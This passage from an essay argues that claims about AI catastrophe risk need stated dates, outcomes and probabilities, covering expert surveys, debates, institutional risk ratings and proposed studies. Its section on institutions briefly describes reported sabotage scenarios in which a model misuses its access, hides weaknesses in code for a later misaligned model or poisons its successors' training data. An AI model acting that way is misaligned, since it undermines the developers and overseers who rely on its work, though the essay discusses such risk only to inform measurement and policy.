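Like Grace and colleagues, Adamczewski combines the formats in his main results, but he thinks the results for each format should also be available. A survey team can easily publish both. The large surveys don't seem to have used the second format for existential catastrophe. They could ask by what year the risk reaches 1%, 5% and 20%, as long as respondents can answer "never".

Researchers should next ask for the risk if advanced AI arrives. The same people should also give their overall risk and their chance of arrival, so that researchers can check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, a 10% risk of catastrophe by then if it arrives, and an 8% risk overall. AGI accounts for only 4 of those 8 percentage points. The other 4 must come from the 60% chance that AGI doesn't arrive, so the risk in that case would have to be nearly 7%. The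 person may believe that, but probably hasn't noticed that their answers imply it.

A question conditional on AGI's arrival also needs to state a period. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could give very different answers for "within ten years of AGI's arrival" and "at any time after AGI's arrival." Asking about both would separate people who think the danger will come slowly from people who think it is small. The 2022 and 2023 studies couldn't clearly separate these groups.

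A survey should show how much people disagree. Adamczewski recommends never reporting only the year by which experts expect an even chance of advanced AI. He would give the median probability for two dates, plus the range that contains the middle half of answers. He reports a median of 20% for automation by 2048, with the middle half of answers ranging from 1% to 60%, and a median of 80% by 2103, with the middle half ranging from 25% to 100%. For a very short summary, he suggests saying that experts think automation is unlikely to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be by 2103.

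Earlier charts of the survey had a shaded band around the average, but it showed only how precisely the researchers had measured that average. The band was narrow because so many people answered. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart.

The median can also fall where few experts' estimates lie. When Adamczewski plotted experts' estimates of the chance that all occupations could be automated by 2080 or 2100, he found one cluster near zero and another near 100%. The mean has a different problem with small risks, because it barely changes when a low estimate falls further. If two people give 1% and 10%, their mean is 5.5%. If the first person's estimate drops tenfold to 0.1%, the mean is still about 5%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds instead gives 3.2% in the first case and 1% in the second.

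A survey that collects only one number per person can't separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues asked experts for a range as well as a best guess, and found that disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts.

### Debates

At the start of a debate about AI risk, each side should give its probabilities that a specified kind of AI will arrive, and that the harm will occur, by each of the same few dates. The moderator can then ask each side to suppose that the other is right about arrival, and to say what would change in its view.

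For 2050, Maya estimates the risk at 16% and Owen estimates it at 2%. If she adopts his arrival dates but keeps her conditional risk, her estimate falls to 4%. If he adopts her arrival dates but keeps his conditional risk, his estimate rises to 8%. Each revised estimate still differs from the other person's original by a factor of two because they disagree about conditional risk.

Other answers would be just as informative. If Owen raised his estimate to 16%, he and Maya would have disagreed only about when AI will arrive. If he stayed at 2%, his low estimate would not have depended on his expecting AI to arrive late. If he went above 16%, he would consider such an early arrival even more dangerous than Maya does, perhaps because nobody would have had time to prepare.

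The closest existing evidence is the 2023 adversarial collaboration summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The two sides argued for weeks over the same dated questions and barely changed their forecasts, so shared dates probably won't produce agreement. But everyone in that project had dates from the beginning, so it can't show how much confusion the dates prevented. The workshop between the two camps behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is more encouraging, since the participants found a lot of common ground after agreeing on what "strong AGI" meant. But unlike most debaters on a stage, they had chosen to spend two days looking for the source of their disagreement.

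Nobody seems to have tested the exchange of dates in front of an audience. One way would be to hold the same debate twice, with and without the opening numbers, and ask listeners afterwards what each speaker thinks the risk is by 2050. Some speakers will refuse to give a number, but a moderator can still ask whether they would be surprised to see such AI by 2040. The answer is enough to distinguish speakers who share Mitchell's view of the timing from those who share LeCun's.

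### Institutions that call a risk low

An institution that calls a risk low should say which models the rating covers and when it expires. Anthropic did part of this in 2025, when it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model misusing its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic also argued that the rating applied to future models within a specified scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. Such a rating can expire when a new model falls outside that scope, instead of on a set date.

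Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gave sabotage the same rating. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6 but covered all of the company's models, including those used only internally. Anthropic expected to publish a new report every three to six months. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The February rating, if taken as a forecast for the whole year, was therefore out of date within six months.

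Anthropic also changed its categories between the two reports. The February report covered four kinds of danger, while *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists three for the August report. A reader has to check that the ratings describe the same outcome before comparing them.

The dates on a risk report may show how old the evidence is, but not how long the conclusions will hold. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March.

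A claim about sabotage risk needs two dates, one for the act and one for the harm, because they can be years apart. For example, Anthropic considers the possibility that a model might hide a weakness in code to help a later misaligned model, or poison the training data of its successors. "Very low risk until August" could mean that such an act is unlikely before August, or only that a catastrophe is unlikely before then.

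Readers also need to know whose risk the rating describes. Anthropic distinguishes between the danger its models add beyond what other developers' systems already pose and the danger there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The added danger could be low simply because other developers' models are just as dangerous.

A complete rating might therefore be: "The chance that a model we use before 1 February 2027 takes an action that leads to a catastrophe by 2040 is below 0.1%. This rating expires on 1 February 2027, or sooner if we start using a model that can work unsupervised for a week." (The numbers are invented.) Anthropic's change of rating is good evidence that such claims quickly become outdated. No one has tested whether an expiry date would stop people from quoting an old rating. Journalists mixed up time periods in September 2026, which suggests that some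 would leave the date out.

### Objections to giving dates and numbers

Many people think probabilities of catastrophe are falsely precise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity. Grace and colleagues also treat the large effects of wording in their survey as evidence against the accuracy of the answers.

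This is a good argument against giving precise probabilities, but a complete claim can use a range. "There is a 1% to 20% chance that AI will kill us by 2050" shows how unsure the speaker is much better than "AI could kill us" does. Even without a number, stating the outcome and the date helps show whether two people are talking about the same thing. Someone who can't give even a range for any date should say so, so that listeners know not to treat their worry as a forecast.

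Offering dates might also change the answers, because people asked about 2035, 2050 and 2100 may assume that these are the years that matter. As AI Impacts found with the two question formats, it's hard to tell which answers are more reliable, so nobody can simply correct for the shift. Researchers can give different dates to randomly assigned survey groups and compare the answers. In a debate, each speaker can write down the period they had in mind before anyone suggests one.

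A campaigner may worry more about what happens if the date passes without a catastrophe. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 thinks it very probably won't happen by then. If a listener starts out thinking that this estimate and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right, reaching the date without a catastrophe should lower their confidence in the 10% only from 50% to about 47%. The public may well be less forgiving and remember the claim as "AI will kill us by 2030". Giving two dates, such as 10% by 2030 and 30% by 2050, should help because it tells people in advance that the danger doesn't end in 2030. There is no direct evidence on how audiences would react.

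Dated claims can also earn credibility for the people who make them. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. Once such a question is resolved, one group's forecasts will look much better than the other's, and neither group can easily say that it meant something else.

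The last objection is that arguing about dates distracts people from deciding what to do, and sometimes it does. Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, but both think the world needs a plan. People can test whether a date matters by picking a policy and asking how late AI would have to arrive before they'd stop supporting it. Many people would probably support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies no matter when AI arrives, so they don't need to keep discussing dates. For an emergency halt to training, the answer might be 2040, which would make the forecast worth arguing about.

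### How to measure what horizons explain

Finding out how often time horizons explain disagreement would take two studies, one of what people say in public and one of what they believe.

For the first, researchers would collect a single year's public exchanges in which two people contradict each other about the danger of AI, including formal debates, published replies and arguments on social media. They would draw 200 at random. Two coders would apply the four-question rule from the six public disputes without seeing each other's answers. If a fifth of the sampled disagreements depended on the time period, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

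The researchers should correct the coders' agreement for chance, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each find a difference in time period in 10% of disputes, they will agree on 82% of disputes by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Agreeing on 90% would therefore give a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

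Coding can't reveal what people would have said if asked for a date, so the second study would be an experiment. Researchers would recruit about 350 pairs of people who disagree about whether AI is an existential risk. Everyone would first give an undated probability of existential catastrophe from AI and rate from 0 to 10 how much they disagree with their partner. A random half of the pairs would then exchange probabilities of both the catastrophe and the arrival of a stated kind of AI for 2035, 2050 and 2100. The other half would spend the same time exchanging reasons without dates.

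Everyone would then rate the disagreement again, and the second half would give their dated probabilities after that. The second half is needed as a comparison because people may feel closer to anyone they have just talked to. With 175 pairs in each half, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two halves.

The probabilities would also show how much of each pair's gap comes from each kind of difference. If Maya and Owen took part, they would begin with 19% and 0.2%. On a logarithmic scale, that 95-fold gap splits up as follows, depending on the date the researchers use to compare them (the shares are rounded):

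| Shared date | Difference of period | Difference of arrival date | Difference of conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 14% | 71% | 15% |
| 2050 | 54% | 30% | 15% |
| 2100 | 81% | 4% | 15% |

The same two people's answers could therefore suggest that disagreement is mostly about the period or mostly about arrival dates, depending on which shared date the researchers choose. The researchers would have to choose it before seeing any answers, and ideally publish the results for all three.

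Researchers should also recruit some pairs who agree at the start. A few of those pairs will discover that they had different years in mind and that they disagree. A study of only people who were already arguing would miss these pairs.
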